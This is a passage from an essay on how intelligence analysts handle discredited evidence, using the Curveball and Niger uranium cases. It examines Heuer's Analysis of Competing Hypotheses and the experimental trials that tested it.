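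In December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. She said the evidence supposedly confirming his account showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have found some of the rest in published sources. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case, and the analyst's view prevailed. The operations officer's doubts never reached Powell.

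At that point people had doubted Curveball, but nobody had shown that he was lying. The analysts' resistance is therefore a clearer example of a mindset leading people to keep trusting a source than of an impression outlasting discredited evidence. Stubbornness was not the only reason they resisted. They had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and the foreign services that privately doubted Curveball still officially supported his reporting. The commission mainly blamed the analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, but also criticised managers for failing to pursue the doubts.

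Events after the invasion fit the bias Heuer described more closely. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was entirely false, but other analysts and senior managers continued to support him. In January 2004, most of the remaining analysts were convinced by travel records showing that he had been outside Iraq when he claimed to be working on the weapons. The CIA finally questioned him in March and formally recalled his reports in May.

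But managers can delay a correction even when they no longer believe the story. According to the CIA's inspector general, the managers were waiting for the search in Iraq to finish and for a chance to interview Curveball, while their own analysts disagreed. Analysts told the commission that managers also worried about how backing away from the story would look. Heuer used few historical examples, partly because of "the difficulty of demonstrating" that a particular misjudgment resulted mainly from the biases he described, and the Curveball case presents the same difficulty.

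The commission also recorded a case in which analysts gave up a conclusion after its evidence was discredited. Before the war, the CIA had reported that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, and for months it failed to check the documents behind the claim. International inspectors found that the documents were forged. The CIA agreed, and in April 2003 it recalled three reports. In June, its analysts told the director that without the forged documents they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

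## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses correct the problem?

Heuer advises analysts on how to handle vivid, missing and consistent evidence, but he offers no remedy in his passage on discredited evidence. The closest he comes is in his book's eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, where he sets out the method of that name (ACH).

Heuer thinks most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, but much of the same evidence would support other answers too. An analyst using ACH compares several hypotheses at once and concentrates on the evidence against them. The method has eight steps:

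1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to have appeared but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
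5. Draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it.
6. Ask how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

In step three, the analyst looks for diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Heuer's example of weak diagnostic evidence is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. In step five, the analyst compares how much evidence there is against each hypothesis, and the one with the least is probably the most likely. Supporting evidence matters much less, because an analyst can compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis.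 Heuer treats the count of evidence against each hypothesis as a rough ranking and leaves the decision to the analyst.

Step six comes closest to addressing discredited evidence. Heuer suggests asking whether the foreign authorities know about a key source, considering how the situation would look to someone planning a deception, and going back to the original material instead of relying on someone else's interpretation. An analyst who did this for Iraq's mobile laboratories would have had to examine Curveball closely. Step eight may also help, because it is harder to explain away a finding after writing down in advance that it would change the conclusion.

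In step six, analysts consider how their conclusion would change if a few critical items of evidence were wrong, but they do this while the evidence still looks sound. Heuer doesn't say what to do when an item in a finished matrix later proves worthless. Deleting its row may not be enough.

### What deleting a report leaves behind

In an invented example, an analyst is judging whether a country is about to attack its neighbour (hypothesis A) or is only holding an exercise (hypothesis B). An agent reports that the army has orders to attack, but the country has not called up the reservists it would need for a war. Troops are moving towards the border, which fits either hypothesis. Having read the agent's report, the analyst takes the movement as a sign of attack.

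The table shows how strongly each item counts against each hypothesis, from 0 for not at all to 2 for strongly.

| Evidence | Against A (attack) | Against B (exercise) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent reports orders to attack | 0 | 2 |
| No call-up of reservists | 2 | 0 |
| Troops move towards the border | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

Hypothesis A leads because it has less evidence against it. Then the analyst learns that the agent is under hostile control and strikes out the agent's report, which leaves the totals tied at 2.

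Deleting a row does not undo its effect on the other ratings, so the tie is still partly due to the agent. The analyst counted the troop movement against an exercise only because the agent had said that an attack was coming. If the analyst re-rates the movement as neutral, A has 2 points against it and B has none, so B leads.

This is what we would expect from Heuer's causal account of the bias. It would be better to rate all the remaining evidence again, or to have a colleague who never saw the agent's report rate it. The eight steps do not include either of these, or recording which ratings depended on which reports.

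Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis causes a different problem. Suppose an item has a 90% chance of appearing if A is true and a 40% chance if B is true. It would not be very surprising in either case, so an analyst might score it 0 for both or remove it in step four. But it more than doubles the odds on A, and three independent items like it would turn even odds into about 11 to 1 in favor of A. Heuer suggests writing such probabilities in the matrix as an optional refinement, but he gives no rule for combining them or for including the base rate, which is how common something is before considering the evidence on the particular case.

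### Trials of the method

Heuer calls ACH "surprisingly effective" and says it is proven, but his chapter reports no trial of it. His main example is an intelligence failure in which, he implies, analysts had not used ACH. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding its preparations. It might have, but the missing hypothesis is easy to identify once the outcome is known.

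Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and took the course later.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he came from the Conda tribe. The next most likely tribe, at 31%, was the largest in the region, so an analyst needed both the base rates and the evidence to reliably get the right answer.

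| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier judgments | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst's written work allowed the comparison.)

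Neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. The groups were small, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The clearest differences were in how the analysts worked. ACH users were much less likely to consider the base rates, which the method doesn't mention, and much more likely to carry out the check in step six.

That check was unlikely to improve their answers. According to the instructions, the prisoner had taken a truth serum and his information was accurate, so there was no false evidence to find.

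A separate analysis of the same trial found one clear advantage for ACH. Its users were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. But this didn't help them estimate the probabilities. The estimates for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% for ACH users and 154% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

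Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave participants evidence from less trustworthy sources. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, with labels ranging from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". Participants first estimated how likely a report with each label was to be right. The researchers could then use each person's estimates to calculate what that person should have concluded.

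People using ACH came no closer to those answers than people using no particular method. They were also slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that differed only in having the two hypotheses swapped, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

The ACH users' matrices are more relevant to discredited evidence. If an informant has a 50% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, his report is worthless and should count equally against both hypotheses. Yet participants still treated reports they had themselves put at 50% as support for the informant's claim. They gave these reports about 32% of the weight of a report they considered certain, though this figure is approximate because the ratings varied a great deal. ACH did not prevent this error, though it may not have caused it, since the other group filled in no matrices for comparison.

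Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. An analyst with this habit would probably also overlook how much one report had influenced their reading of another.

Two other experiments looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or overvalue evidence for a favoured hypothesis. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that ACH reduced the bias in those without experience of analysis, but not in experienced people, who had shown less bias to begin with. According to Dhami and colleagues, ACH did not seem to make participants more willing to change hypotheses. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Confirmation bias also affected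 the scores people entered in the matrix, as in the invented example above.

A more recent trial tested whether ACH reduces expert witnesses' tendency to favour whoever hires them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Participants imagined working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. Those on the defence side emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those on the alleged victim's side did. ACH had no significant effect on this emphasis or on how credible participants found the allegation.

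The comparison was demanding because the participants without ACH followed the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to consider other hypotheses and try to rule them out. But a 2025 study by the same researchers also found that ACH did not improve how people searched for or evaluated evidence.

Step six has hardly been tested. Otzipka and Volbert guided their participants through steps two to five only, and the procedure in the graffiti cases went straight from the matrix to the final probabilities. The trial with British analysts included the step, but all the evidence in its problem was true. These results are a good reason to doubt the scoring method, but they are little help in judging whether questioning key evidence works when some of it is false.

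### When credibility changes

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami and other researchers looked more closely at how people respond to the credibility of evidence. The first of their two studies examined the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Some saw Heuer's layout, with a column for each hypothesis, some saw the same matrix with a row for each hypothesis instead, and others read the evidence as ordinary text.

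In one problem, people would choose the first hypothesis if they considered only supporting evidence and the second if they took account of contrary evidence. Of the 55 people who used Heuer's layout, 34 chose the first hypothesis, as did 37 of the 55 who read text, but only 20 of the 51 who used the sideways matrix did. The sideways matrix, which has a row for each hypothesis, may be easier to use because people can consider one hypothesis at a time. None of the participants had trained in ACH, so the result concerns the layout and not the full method.

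Maegherman and colleagues found in 2020 that people taught ACH may not use its matrix. In their trial of 191 law students, only about a third of those taught ACH reported using the matrix. On average the students rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. ACH made no difference to how guilty students thought the suspect was. Students in both groups mostly chose to look for evidence that might clear him, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to correct.

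The 2024 paper also tested whether people responded to credibility. Two of the problems gave high, medium and low credibility to different items of evidence, so that a careful reader should choose the first hypothesis in one problem and the second in the other. The layout made no real difference to how many people switched. Of those who initially chose the first hypothesis, 77% switched with Heuer's layout, 78% with the sideways matrix and 75% with text.

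For the second study, the researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets, all using Heuer's layout. Judging by their answers to two of the problems, about 66% took account of evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence and 15% counted only contrary evidence. The confirmation bias that ACH is supposed to prevent was therefore uncommon in this group.

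Overall, 83% changed their choice when the credibility ratings changed. The share was 98% among those who weighed evidence on both sides, 73% among those who counted only supporting evidence, and 33% among those who counted only contrary evidence. Analysts are supposed to use the last of these approaches in step five of ACH.

The 33% represents only three people out of nine. Participants also chose their own way of weighing the evidence, so the nine may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how well they understood the task. In addition, ACH involves considering how credible each item is as well as counting contrary evidence. The result justifies testing the scoring rule further, but it doesn't prove that the rule makes people ignore credibility.

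These problems did not directly test whether people adjust enough when supporting evidence is discredited, though the researchers describe them that way. The credibility ratings differed between two separate problems, and nobody formed a belief from a report and then learned that the report was worthless. The study's 83% figure therefore provides little evidence about belief perseverance. A direct test would withdraw a report after analysts had completed a matrix, then compare their new conclusions with those of analysts who had never seen the report.

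### The case for keeping ACH

Heuer says that ACH does "guarantee an appropriate process of analysis," though he does not promise the right answer. He says it also leaves an audit trail, a record of what evidence the analyst used and how. If a source were discredited, colleagues could use that record to find every conclusion that rested on his reports. In the Iraq case, analysts had to remember for themselves that a fabricator's report was unreliable.

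An audit trail is useful only as far as it matches the analyst's actual reasoning. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own revised matrix, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. Heuer anticipates such mismatches and tells analysts to go back and add whatever they left out. But even a complete matrix would show only that the analyst had rated the troop movement as evidence against an exercise, not that the agent's report was the reason for that rating.

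Heuer also recommends that colleagues use the matrix to find out exactly where they disagree. There is little evidence on this use. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger where the members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that a group benefits from including people who disagree, as Heuer advises for step one.

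Defenders can also object that the trials are artificial, because real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and work with ambiguous evidence, some of it planted. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH ought to do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, so its failure on the tidy one is a bad sign. This is a good answer about the scoring rule, which should work best when the evidence is clear. It is less convincing about the rest of the method, because a problem that supplies all the hypotheses and only true evidence gives analysts no chance to think of a neglected explanation or catch a deception.

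In the British trial, only 5 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH relied solely on contrary evidence, as the training required, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. A defender of ACH could also argue, then, that most of them weren't really using it. But they had just taken the course and had written instructions in front of them, so analysts under pressure at work probably wouldn't follow the rule any more closely.

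They may also have been right to ignore Heuer's rule. The UK Ministry of Defence's own handbook departs from it by telling analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up the scores. This method includes the supporting evidence that Heuer's count leaves out, but an analyst who deleted a discredited report would still have to reconsider every score that the report had influenced.
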